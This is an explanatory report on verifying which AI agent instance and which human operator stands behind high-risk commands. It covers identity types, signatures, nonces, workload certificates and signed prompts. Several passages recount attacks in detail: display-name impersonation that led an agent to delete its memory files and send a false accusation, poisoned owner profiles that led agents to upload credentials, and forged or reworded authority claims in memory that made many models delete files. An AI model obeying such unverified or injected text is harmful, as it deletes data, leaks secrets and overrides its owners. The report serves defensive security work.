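# Authenticating the instance and operator behind high-risk commands to AI systems

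## Models, instances, operators and commands

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the tool requests in the model's output. Some tools only search a folder, while others can delete a database, pay an invoice or put a program on the internet. Agents take commands in ordinary language from people and other agents, so someone has to check where a high-risk command came from before the agent carries it out. This check is old and fairly well understood for human computer users, but it is harder for agents, largely because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the same model.

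This report uses one example throughout. A software firm runs a model as instance A, whose work includes publishing the firm's programs to customers. The firm's engineers have also made an exact copy, instance B, for testing. Both run on the same cluster, a group of linked machines. They have the same weights, instructions and tools, and differ only in that the firm's rules allow A, but not B, to publish. Dana is the operator, the person entitled to command the system, and she is allowed to order "publish release 4.2". The order ultimately reaches a publishing service, the relying party, which checks the proof of identity and then acts or refuses.

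### What "the AI" can refer to

An engineer who reads in a log that "the AI" published a release learns very little, because "the AI" can refer to several types of identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 standards, papers and industry reports and distinguished four types. The last column of the table applies them to Dana's firm.

| Type | What it picks out | Typical evidence | How long it lasts | A and B |
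|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and their origin | A model card, or a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights | Until somebody retrains the model | The same |
| Agent | The configured deployment: standing instructions, persona, tools | An agent card, or a hash of the instructions | A session or task | The same |
| Workload | One running process or container | A short-lived certificate for that process | As long as the process runs | Different |
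| Delegated | Authority that comes from a person or organisation | An access token that records the grant | As long as the grant | Different: only A may publish for Dana |

At the model level, two deployments of the same weights count as one identity, however differently they behave. Even perfect proof about the weights therefore applies equally to both. The agent level adds standing instructions, tools and credentials, all of which people can change. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because an attacker can insert instructions or steal a credential without altering the model.

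A and B differ at the workload level. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once, and each process can be identified by its own certificate. The certificate does not guarantee what the process will do next. Otsuka and colleagues point out that delegated authority differs in kind from the rest, since a model, an agent or a workload can each carry it. An AI agent has no legal personhood, so any right it has to publish software must trace back to a person or organisation that does.

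Few organisations seem to keep these levels apart. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% use shared API keys for them. An API key is a string that a program presents to gain entry. It is a bearer secret, which means it works for anyone who holds a copy. If A and B share a key, their requests reach the publishing service as if they came from a single caller.

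An instance here is one running execution of a model with its own context (the text it is working from), memory and permissions. It is similar to a workload, but not quite the same. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), which considers which part of an AI system might have a mind, draws a distinction that is also useful for security. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model, and a virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Successive steps of one conversation can run on servers in different states, and one graphics processor can handle several conversations in parallel. The instance and the machine therefore have to be identified separately.

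At Dana's firm, A and B may well send their text to one shared model server. A certificate for that server would cover both of them. To tell them apart, the certificate has to belong to the separate program that keeps A's context and sends A's requests. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) similarly requires two instances of the same implementation running at the same time to have distinct identities. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and has no official standing, but this requirement seems hard to dispute.

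### Four checks that can fail separately

Knowing which instance is which solves only part of the problem, because identification, authentication, authorisation and intent are different things. A system can get three of them right and still do damage by getting the fourth wrong.

Identification means picking out one party by a name. The *Glossary* accompanying the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an identifier as belonging to one entity within its context and never to any other. Suppose that A and B both work under the name "release-agent". Each has a valid credential, is allowed to edit the release notes, and does what its user wanted. When an error turns up in the notes, the engineers cannot tell from the log which instance wrote it, so they do not know which one to stop.

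Authentication checks that a party is who or what it claims to be. According to NIST, the claimant proves that it possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that belongs to the account. Suppose B sends a request under A's name to a service that looks up the name but asks for no proof. The wrong instance then publishes release 4.2, quite possibly from a test build, even though the name is unique, the rule that A may publish is correct, and Dana does want the release out. Someone who steals A's key could also publish under A's name. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from four other countries co-wrote, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys where organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly.

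Authorisation is the decision whether an authenticated party may do a particular thing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example of it failing. An organisation gives a patch-installing agent write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Stronger proof of the insider's identity would not prevent this, because no part of the system checks whether that person may order the deletion. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that is misled into using its authority for the wrong party.

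That leaves intent, which is whether the authorised person meant this action. NIST's glossary has an old example from the web, in which a customer who is logged in to her bank clicks a malicious link in an email and sets off a large transfer. The bank has identified her correctly and she is authorised to move the money, but she did not intend the transfer. NIST also uses the term "authentication intent" more narrowly, for a step such as a button press that confirms a person wanted to sign in, but not what they wanted done afterwards.

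When an agent carries out a person's command, the person's intent can be lost even without an attacker. For example, Dana writes "get 4.2 ready", and A publishes it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for outside help with questions including "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre.

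### Signatures and nonces

Much of the stronger machinery for authentication rests on the digital signature. It works in three steps.

1. A's program generates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key to itself and registers the public key with the publishing service.
2. To send an order *m*, the program combines the exact text of *m* with the private key and computes a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*).
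3. The service computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*). The result is "valid" only if the matching private key signed exactly that text. If somebody changes "4.2" to "4.3" on the way, the check fails.

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one that passes. This is useful in disputes over who wrote a message. If two parties share a single secret key instead, either could have written it, and nobody can tell from the record which one did.

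A signature does not show when somebody sent the message. Suppose the firm publishes release 4.2 on Monday, finds a serious fault and withdraws it on Tuesday. On Wednesday, somebody who recorded Monday's signed order sends it again. The signature is still valid, so a service that checks only signatures will publish the faulty release again. NIST lists protection against such replay attacks among the things a digital signature does not provide.

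To prevent this, the service answers each request with a challenge containing a nonce *n*, a value it has never used before. A's program signs the order and the nonce together, *s* = Sign(private key, *m* ‖ *n*), where ‖ means "followed by". The service verifies the signature and removes *n* from its list of outstanding challenges. The recording replayed on Wednesday contains Monday's nonce, so the service refuses it. NIST's definition requires only that a nonce never repeat under the same key. Random nonces are better here because an attacker who briefly controls A's program could otherwise predict future nonces and have the program sign orders with them in advance.

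These checks prove control of a key, but they identify instance A only if no other instance has that key. If the private key is stored in an ordinary file and the engineers copied that file when they made B, B also passes every check above.

Even this much protection appears uncommon in the connections between agents and their tools. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 indexed servers for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to tools, and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection. The count is his own and covers publicly listed servers. A firm's internal publishing service may be better protected.

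### What makes a command high-risk

Authenticating the instance and operator behind every command would take too much effort. A high-risk command is one whose effects are severe or hard to undo, such as deletion, payment, publication or the export of model weights. Severity and reversibility are separate. Emptying a scratch folder that has no backup is irreversible but harmless, while a mistaken payment may leave a company unable to pay its staff even if the bank returns the money a week later.

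According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the party that acted can put it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper grades tool calls from R0, for those that only read, up to R4, which includes intended delivery to outsiders even where the sender can delete the message later. "Publish release 4.2" belongs in R4 because the firm can remove the file from its own server but not from its customers' machines. For the same reason, exported weights cannot be recalled.

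Other commands are harder to grade. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. The differences show how much a grade depends on assumptions about who might be watching and who can carry out the repair. They don't measure accuracy, because Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

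A command's risk also depends on the privileges it grants. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's action by its reversibility, by whether it reaches beyond the user's own objects, and by whether it gives another party standing access. The access criterion catches commands that look routine. Adding B to the list of instances allowed to publish doesn't delete anything or spend money, and an administrator can reverse it in a minute, but until she does, any test run can reach customers. The twelve action classes in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) follow the same logic, with moving funds ninth, deploying to production eleventh, and creating sub-agents or granting credentials to another agent last.

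A firm still has to decide how to handle each grade. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and describes how one company, Dayos, sorts its internal IT requests. Dayos scores each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer. The agent does not touch the top tier, about 10% of tickets, which includes production deployments. Dayos puts password resets in the lowest tier, which is debatable on the privilege criterion because anyone who obtains a reset gains access to the account. Dana's firm goes further than Dayos by letting A publish at all, so it needs a check that Dayos does not.

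### Who may give the order

Dana's right to order a release comes from the firm, but her order may reach A indirectly. IMDA describes a common arrangement in which one supervising agent calls specialist agents as if they were tools, and some agents can also create sub-agents for parts of a job. Here, Dana tells the supervising instance, or orchestrator, to have release 4.2 out by five o'clock. The orchestrator divides up the work and sends A the command "publish release 4.2", so A's immediate commander is another model instance.

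Proposed standards already allow for this. In *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a suggested extension of a common sign-in protocol, the "delegator" who gives an agent its authority may be a human user or another agent, and a delegation chain records the steps back to the original user. Sharif also allows the principal, the party for whom an agent acts, to be a service, which suits a job that runs every night with nobody present. The operator in this example is always a person or an organisation, because somebody has to answer for the release. An orchestrator can pass on Dana's authority but has none of its own, so if it sends A an order that Dana never gave, that order has no more authority than one from a stranger.

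### Four questions for the publishing service

When the request to publish release 4.2 arrives, the service needs four answers.

1. Which instance is asking? It has to be A. The weights and the instructions cannot settle this, because B has the same ones.
2. On which machine? A may run on one machine in the morning and another at night, and other people's software may share either, so the answer has to hold at the moment of the request. Whether organisations should tie agent identities to particular hardware at all is another question that Booth and colleagues left open.
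3. For which person? It has to be Dana, whether she wrote to A herself or an orchestrator passed on an order that she really gave.
4. For which exact action? Dana ordered the publication of one particular file, once. Her order does not cover release 4.3, or whatever happens to be in the release folder at the time.

The four answers must also concern the same request. Dana's genuine approval of release 4.1 last month does not authorize anyone to publish 4.2, even with fresh proof that A is asking.

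## Identity claims written in the model's input

The simplest way to answer the publishing service's four questions, writing the answers into the request, fails because anyone who can get text to the model can write the same words. If the firm instructed the model to obey only Dana and Instance A, for example, an impostor could open a message with "This is Dana" or "Instance A here".

### One sequence of tokens

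A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. Before each step, the host (the ordinary software that runs the model) builds this sequence from the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, along with the user's message, notes saved in memory and the results of earlier tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, writes an agent's input as *x* = *S* ‖ *M* ‖ *T*, where *S* is the system prompt, *M* is memory and *T* is tool output. An attacker may be able to write to *M* or influence *T*, and so insert text that claims any level of authority.

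The host does mark where each part of the input begins, and the model receives those marks. Leong trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on four open-weight models. The probes distinguished system, user, memory and retrieved text with 97.5–100% accuracy, but fell to chance when Leong removed the marks. A stricter test on two of the models controlled for marks and position. The probes in that test separated two phrasings from the same source, "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order", at least as well as they separated different sources, so they may only have been detecting the wording. Under the rules Leong set beforehand, the test can't settle whether the models also represent the source beyond such surface cues.

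Even a model that read every mark correctly could not authenticate anyone, because a mark shows where the host put a piece of text and not who wrote it. Suppose Dana sends "publish release 4.2", and the model's input is *x*. A stranger sends the same words from another account, and the host passes on the words but not the account, which gives the input *x*′. The two sequences are identical, so

P(publish | *x*) = P(publish | *x*′).

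Further training can raise or lower both probabilities, but it cannot make them differ. The model can tell the two cases apart only if the host adds something to the input that the stranger cannot choose, such as a verified account number. The host then does the authenticating, and the model only reads the result.

Requiring Dana to give the model a secret phrase does not help much, because the phrase is a bearer secret, which works for anyone who has it. The phrase has to be in the system prompt. Instance B has the same system prompt, so it has the phrase too, as does anyone who gets either instance to repeat its instructions.

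### A copied display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where an agent had a usable identifier and still obeyed an impostor. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services. One agent, Ash, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. It had its own virtual machine and took orders from its owner, Chris, mainly over the chat service Discord.

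A Discord account has a permanent user ID and a display name that its holder can change. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash, an AI agent owned by Chris, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the user ID still matched the earlier messages.

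The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded from there, so it had no earlier ID to compare. It accepted the researcher as Chris based on the display name and the tone of the messages. It obeyed an order to shut down the system, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of dealings with people, and let the researcher change its name and reassign administrative access. After the two weeks, one of the team used the same trick to make Ash email a false accusation against a named person to its whole contact list.

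The check in the original channel worked only because the evidence happened to be in the context. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions so that it is present in every channel. Having the host compare the IDs before a message reaches the model would be safer still, because that check would not depend on how the model interprets the conversation. The case shows that such a takeover can happen, but it involved only one agent and one impersonator, so it can't be used to estimate how often takeovers happen.

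### A poisoned owner profile

An ID in the instructions helps only as long as nobody rewrites the instructions. OpenClaw keeps its instructions and a profile of the owner in text files, which it loads into the model's context. The agent can edit these files itself, which is how it learns its owner's preferences.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested the effects of an attacker inserting content into those files. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with a working Gmail account, a Stripe payment account in test mode and local files. In the first session of one two-session attack, a message leads the agent to record an address in the owner's profile as the owner's backup location. In the second, a request to copy some settings to "my backup location" leads the agent to look up the address and upload the owner's credentials to the attacker. The agent refused to make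 this upload before the profile was poisoned. According to Wang and colleagues, the poisoned agent still treats the upload as sensitive but believes the owner has approved the destination.

The team tested 12 kinds of harm, from leaked medical records to unauthorised refunds, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

| Model | Harmful action without poisoning | Agent accepted the planted text | Harmful action after attempted poisoning |
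|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 96.2% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 65.4% | 33.1% |

These attacks targeted four files, including the agent's persona and working rules as well as the owner's profile, so the figures do not measure attacks on the profile alone. The researchers planted the text by messaging the agent, which assumes an attacker can reach it.

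As a defence, the team instructed the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files. The share of planted entries that got through fell from 87% to 5% on average. The share of legitimate updates that got through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. This is roughly what one would expect if the models cannot tell an owner's update from an attacker's by reading it, because they could then block the attacker's updates only by rejecting nearly all updates.

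### Forged authority in a memory record

Leong measured the effect of a claim of rank more directly. The test agent was a file assistant with a tool that deletes all files. Its system prompt required it to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. One memory record contained an instruction to preserve the files. A forged record, under a header claiming high authority, contained an order to purge the project directory. The baseline used the same order without the header. Leong counted only properly formed calls to the deletion tool, which went to a simulated system.

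Leong ran at least 150 trials per condition on each model between June and August 2026 and obtained results for 45 models. The table shows a selection of these results.

| Model | Deleted without the header | Deleted with the forged header |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Next 80B | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 100% |
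| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen3.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the files in every trial with the forged header, but it also deleted them in 62% of trials without the header, so the header raised the deletion rate by only 38 percentage points.

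There are other reasons to treat the study with caution. In October 2026 Leong revised it and withdrew the headline claims of the first version, including a score that had seemed to show models recognising forgeries while obeying them. Leong works alone and released no code or data with the revision, and nobody else has replicated the numbers. Leong also reached the hosted models through an institutional gateway, so the study names the models Leong requested, which may not be the ones that answered.

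A control from October suggests that rank may not be the main problem. Leong gave ten models a casual message from a colleague, with no title or urgency, which asked for the deletion and mentioned that the directory held only old scratch files. Eight models deleted the files in all 150 trials, o3 in 132 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71. Six of the ten obeyed a forged authority record less often, in between 0 and 40 of 150 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never obeyed the forgery but obeyed the casual note in all 150 trials. The note gave a reason, and nothing in this set-up told the models to preserve the files, so they broke no rule by deleting them, but they had no way of knowing who had written the note.

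Claims of authority matter more when a rule forbids the requested action. In another control, the system prompt allowed only reading, and the user asked for a deletion. When a memory record included a claim that permissions were temporarily elevated, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. An ordinary operational reason of the same length led to no attempts.

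### Three scores for the same trials

All the trials in the table used the same forged message, which named the directory to delete. To test how much the result depends on wording, Leong wrote 50 different authority claims and tried each about ten times on each of 29 models, for 14,294 valid trials. None of these messages named a directory, so the model had to choose one. Memory still marked `/workspace/project` as protected.

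| What counts as a deletion | Average over 29 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A call whose directory contains the protected path as written | 1.21% | 0.5–2.1% |
| A call that covers the protected directory, including one on a folder above it | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% |
| Any call to the deletion tool | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% |

Leong fixed the strictest rule before collecting data, but it missed most of the damage because the models usually chose the parent folder, `/workspace`. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.8% under the strict rule and 80% under the middle one. From the file owner's perspective, the middle rule makes more sense, since deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it. However, Leong chose it after seeing the data, and the simulated system never specified what a deletion would remove. The loosest rule includes calls on unrelated temporary folders, so its rate is best read as an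 upper bound. Without the forged record, all three rates were below 1%.

The middle figure is an average of widely varying rates. Thirteen of the 29 models exceeded 5%, while eight, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, had no deletions under that rule.

### Models that resist

A serious objection to using keys is that developers could perhaps train all models to ignore forged claims, as some already seem to do. Leong's data partly support this. Claude models made no deletions in more than 2,400 trials with explicit authority claims. Raising the claimed rank through five levels never succeeded in 300 trials on two models. An automated attacker that kept rewriting its message also failed in 900 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5.

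Several of the 0% rates rose when the request was reworded. GPT-5.5 never obeyed the version with system-style headers, but deleted in 84% of trials when the request was calm and claimed no authority. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0% to 75.3% on a calmer version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four rewritten attacks, but deleted in 69.3% of trials when the deletion appeared among routine tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash and the other Claude models stayed at 0% on the rewordings Leong tried, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, obeyed the unverified colleague in 71 of 150 trials.

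A low rate of carrying out attacks can also be misleading if the model rarely acts. In one arrangement of the messages, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of the attacks, but also none of the 50 deletions that the user had authorised. Operators also can't assume that a tested model stays the same. Under matched conditions, one server configuration of GPT-4.1 carried out deletions in 1 of 126 trials and another in 16 of 74, although both had the same model name.

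Asking the model to look for forgeries is no more dependable. When Leong told GPT-4.1-mini to report any fabricated authority claims, it flagged the forged record in 141 of 150 trials and deleted in 6. When a longer instruction asked whether such claims appeared authentic or fabricated and then told it to proceed with the user's request, it flagged none and deleted in all 150. Under the shorter instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every forgery but also flagged a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. Two other language models scored these responses, and no person has checked them blind.

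Resistance is still useful because a model that ignores crude forgeries will cause fewer accidents. But the publishing service needs a check that accepts Dana and rejects an impostor. If the impostor's input is identical to Dana's, a model that refuses the impostor will also refuse Dana.

### Signing the prompt

Signed prompts hand the check to ordinary software. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, describes one design, which works as follows.

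1. The application divides the prompt into segments. It labels each as instructions, content or data, and rates it as trusted, partially trusted or untrusted.
2. It computes a hash of each segment together with its labels and signs the hash: *s* = Sign(private key, H(text ‖ labels)).
3. A gateway, which is a separate program in front of the model, recomputes each hash and checks the signature with the public key. If any segment fails, the gateway rejects the whole prompt.
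4. The model receives the text with its labels, along with instructions to treat untrusted segments as material to read and not as orders.

The application is the signer here, so if the firm's chat software signs Dana's message, the signature shows only that the software received some text and rated it. To show that Dana gave the order, the signature must come from a key she controls, and even then someone who takes over her open signing session can obtain a valid one. An orchestrator's label "from Dana" also proves nothing about Dana by itself.

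Peh's gateway also does not prevent replay. A segment can carry a timestamp, but the verification steps do not check it, and there is no nonce. A recorded segment would therefore pass verification again, as Monday's order to publish did on Wednesday.

The verification has to happen outside the model. Checking a signature requires exact arithmetic, but a model predicts likely text and can print "signature valid" without doing the calculation. An attacker can also influence that prediction with text that claims, for example, that the check has already succeeded. If the scheme uses a shared secret key, the model would need the key in its context, where it could leak. A gateway avoids these problems and can discard a forged segment before the model reads it.

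Peh's experiment is weaker evidence for signatures than its headline result suggests. Peh hid instructions in restaurant reviews and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate them. The hidden instructions worked in 260 of 300 attempts on plain prompts and in none of 300 once Peh added labelled segments and told the models to obey only the trusted ones. This defence depends on the models following instructions, and defences of that kind failed on some models in Leong's tests. Peh tested the signature check itself on one forged segment, which the gateway rejected. The added delay is small, at about 2.2 milliseconds per request.

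Leong tested external checks more thoroughly, on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One check allows a memory record into the model's context only if it carries a tag computed with a secret key that the writer and the checker share. In 750 trials, Leong submitted records with a tag from the wrong key, altered content, an expired timestamp or a reused nonce, as well as plain text with no tag. The checker rejected all 750 before any model ran. This confirms that the code works as designed, but it doesn't measure resistance to a determined attacker, who might steal the key or find a bug. Leong separately found and fixed one bug that made the checker accept a correctly tagged record dated ten minutes in the future.

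The other check applies to the model's output. It allows a deletion only if the host has issued a permit, which Leong calls a capability token, that covers the folder in question. The model never sees the permit. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the check blocked every attempt. In 34 of these attempts, the path began in the permitted folder but passed through a link that led out of it, so a check that looked only at the text of the path would have allowed them.

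The gate could not stop a bad request inside the permitted folder. In 42 trials, Leong put an attacker's deletion request into a properly tagged record while the host held a valid permit for that folder. The files were deleted in 31 of them. When Leong later reran the test with a higher limit on the length of the models' output, the count rose to 36. All of the increase came from Claude Sonnet 5, which had ignored every forged record in the main experiment. In this test, the record it received was labeled as having passed verification.

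The same thing could happen at Dana's firm. Suppose A has a valid permit to publish and reads a support ticket in which a customer has written "publish release 4.2 now". The ticket system signs every ticket, so the signature is genuine, and the permit covers the action. Both checks pass even though Dana never gave the order.

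## What can distinguish one copy from another

Signatures and permits help only if an impostor lacks the key used to create them. A copy of an AI instance may have whatever proof of identity the original had when it was copied.

### The copying argument

The difficulty comes down to three premises.

1. Weights, instructions, memory and ordinary key files are all data, and anyone who can read data can copy it exactly.
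2. An instance's answer to a challenge *c* depends only on this data, on *c* and on chance.
3. The publishing service sees only the answers.

It follows that, for any challenge *c* and any possible answer *r*,

P(A answers *r* | *c*) = P(B answers *r* | *c*).

Any rule for accepting answers therefore accepts B as often as it accepts A. If A passes a test 99% of the time, so does B, and a stricter test that lowers B's rate lowers A's by the same amount. A longer interview doesn't help, because after each question and answer the copies still have the same chance of being in any given state. To tell A from B, the service needs evidence of something that the engineers did not copy.

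The first premise holds for data, but a copier may not have access to all of it. Someone who steals only the weights gets no memories, permissions or keys, and some chips are designed never to release the keys they hold. The premise probably holds in the firm's case. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can copy a container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run), a saved model or an API key indefinitely, with no cryptographic distinction between the copies.

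The second premise holds even though language models choose their words partly at random. A and B will often answer the same question differently, but A's own answers differ just as often when someone asks it twice, so a test cannot use these differences to tell A from B. A stronger objection is that A and B may run on different machines, respond at different speeds or send from different network addresses. But these are facts about the machine, so a service that relied on them would reject A after the cluster moved it to another machine, and accept B if B took over A's old place.

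The second premise also describes only the moment of copying. If the engineers copy A at eleven and Dana tells A something at noon, B does not have that information. The service could therefore distinguish A from B by giving A a new secret after the copying, which B would lack until somebody copied A again.

The third premise, that the service relies on answers alone, is the easiest to drop, because the service can also consult the operating system or a register of the instances the firm has started.

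### Hashes and fingerprints of the model

A hash of the weights can't distinguish A from B, because their weights are identical, but it can reveal a changed model. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would reveal that someone had replaced A's model with a tampered one, if the hash comes from a component that measured the loaded weights. Otherwise a program could send the right hash while running a different model.

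A tester can check a model's behavioural fingerprint without access to the file by sending a fixed set of prompts and comparing the answers with earlier ones. This can show, for example, that a supplier has switched to another model without saying so.

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) ran very small neural networks, with 416 weights each, on the same inputs for 20 steps and measured how far their internal states drifted apart. Two networks with different weights differed by 0.68 on average, above the threshold of 0.1 that Suzuki had set beforehand, and all 500 simulated pairs with different weights also exceeded it. Two networks with the same weights differed by exactly zero at every step. The comparison therefore could not tell copies apart, even though the networks were deterministic and Suzuki could read their internal states directly, which made the test much easier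 than fingerprinting a language model from its answers.

Watermarks are patterns that an owner embeds in a model's weights. They may help the owner show that a stolen model is its own, but they can't distinguish one copy from another either, because every copy contains the same pattern.

### Secret phrases and private keys

A secret phrase in A's instructions is also in B's. If the firm gives A a new phrase after the copying, only A has it at first. But A has to reveal the phrase to use it, and anyone who records the exchange can then use it too.

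A private key avoids that problem because A's program never has to reveal it. The program should hold the key outside the model's context and out of reach of its tools, so that no prompt can make the model reveal it. B then fails the signature check if the engineers copied only the model and its instructions. It passes if they cloned the whole machine, because the clone includes the key and can sign any nonce the service sends.

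Sharif requires that an agent's identity never move to another instance without the consent of the authority that issued it. The same draft lets less demanding deployments keep the private key in the agent's memory if the operator prevents unauthorised people from obtaining memory dumps. The requirement then depends on that precaution, because anyone who copies the memory has moved the identity without the issuer's consent. Sharif's example credential lasts three months, and a copy could use it for that long unless somebody noticed and revoked it.

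Another arrangement, which Otsuka and colleagues call a token vault, stores the credential in a separate service and gives the agent only a reference to it, called a handle. When A presents the handle, the vault either makes the request itself or returns a short-lived token for that one request. A thief who copies A gets no lasting credential, but the vault must determine whether A or B is presenting the handle. If the vault accepts the handle alone, the handle is itself a bearer secret.

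### A certificate for each running process

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is a standard for giving programs identities while they run. Its reference software, SPIRE, works as follows.

1. An administrator registers a name, such as `release-agent/a`, and the properties that a process must have to receive it.
2. A's process asks the SPIRE program on its machine for a credential.
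3. That program inspects the process from outside. It can check the user account and the cluster service account under which the process runs, the hash of its container image, and the cloud provider's record of the machine.
4. If the properties match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate for the name. A and the publishing service can then open a connection on which each proves its identity to the other.

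This avoids the copying argument by dropping its third premise. The evidence comes from the operating system and the cluster, not from A's answers.

The firm still has to register a property that differs between A and B. Both run from the same container image, so if the administrator registers only the image's hash, SPIRE gives both the same name. If A runs under a service account that B does not have, the certificate proves that the cluster started this process under A's account. Anyone allowed to start processes under that account can make another A. SPIFFE therefore shifts trust to the cluster's administrators and the machine's software, which is acceptable if the firm controls both but less so on a rented machine.

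The certificate's short lifetime limits the damage from theft. Suppose it lasts one hour, and after 40 minutes someone copies A's memory, certificate and private key. The copy can pass as A for the remaining 20 minutes. After that it needs a new certificate, which it will get if someone starts it under A's account inside the cluster, but not if it runs on an outside machine.

The certificate also covers only one connection. If A's requests pass through a gateway, the publishing service receives the gateway's certificate, not A's. Otsuka and colleagues describe a draft standard, AIMS, that adds a signed token to each request so that the service can still identify A. The token covers the request's method, address and time, and a nonce. When they reviewed the draft, its section on security considerations still read "TODO Security". They also report that the company Block uses SPIFFE, request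 tokens and ordinary access tokens together in production, which shows that the approach is workable but is little evidence of how well it resists copying.

### Weights derived from a private key

Suzuki's main proposal, from August 2026, seems to escape the argument by making the weights depend on the key. It computes them as

*W* = HKDF(*k*, *tag*),

where *k* is the private key, *tag* is a fixed label, and HKDF is a standard function that stretches a short secret into a long string of random-looking numbers. The same key always gives the same weights, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the weights to the key.

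The agent registers on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. It supplies its public key, a hash of *W*, and a zero-knowledge proof that both come from the same private key, which the proof does not reveal. The blockchain accepts a new step only if a proof shows that the step used the registered weights, the result is signed with the private key, and the step continues from the last recorded state. On a test network, one agent completed 166 steps in 2.36 days without a rejection. Each proof takes about 39 seconds on a graphics processor.

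Someone with a perfect copy of the weights but no key cannot sign, so the blockchain rejects the copy. Suzuki acknowledges that the signature would achieve this even if the weights were unrelated to the key. The derivation guards against the key's legitimate holder replacing the weights unnoticed. When Suzuki tested such a replacement, the blockchain rejected the step.

If the copier also takes the key, the copy has the right weights and can sign, so it passes every check. Suzuki keeps the key in plain text on a single machine and accepts that anyone who copies the key can take over the agent. The protocol has no means of recovery. Deriving a new key from the old one would not help, because the thief could do the same calculation.

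Dana's firm couldn't use it for a language model anyway, because the key determines the weights and ordinary training would break that link. Suzuki's network had not been trained.

### The program as the identity

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different risk, that somebody who steals an agent's key can run any program under its name. Its system, BAID, therefore treats the program as the agent's identity. The agent's identifier combines a commitment to the program (in effect a hash), a hash of its configuration, the user's identifier and a readable name. To authenticate, the agent produces a zero-knowledge proof that it is running the committed program. Any change to the program changes the commitment, so a thief with the key but different code cannot produce the proof. In the prototype, generating each proof took 15 to 40 seconds and checking it took less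 than a tenth of a second.

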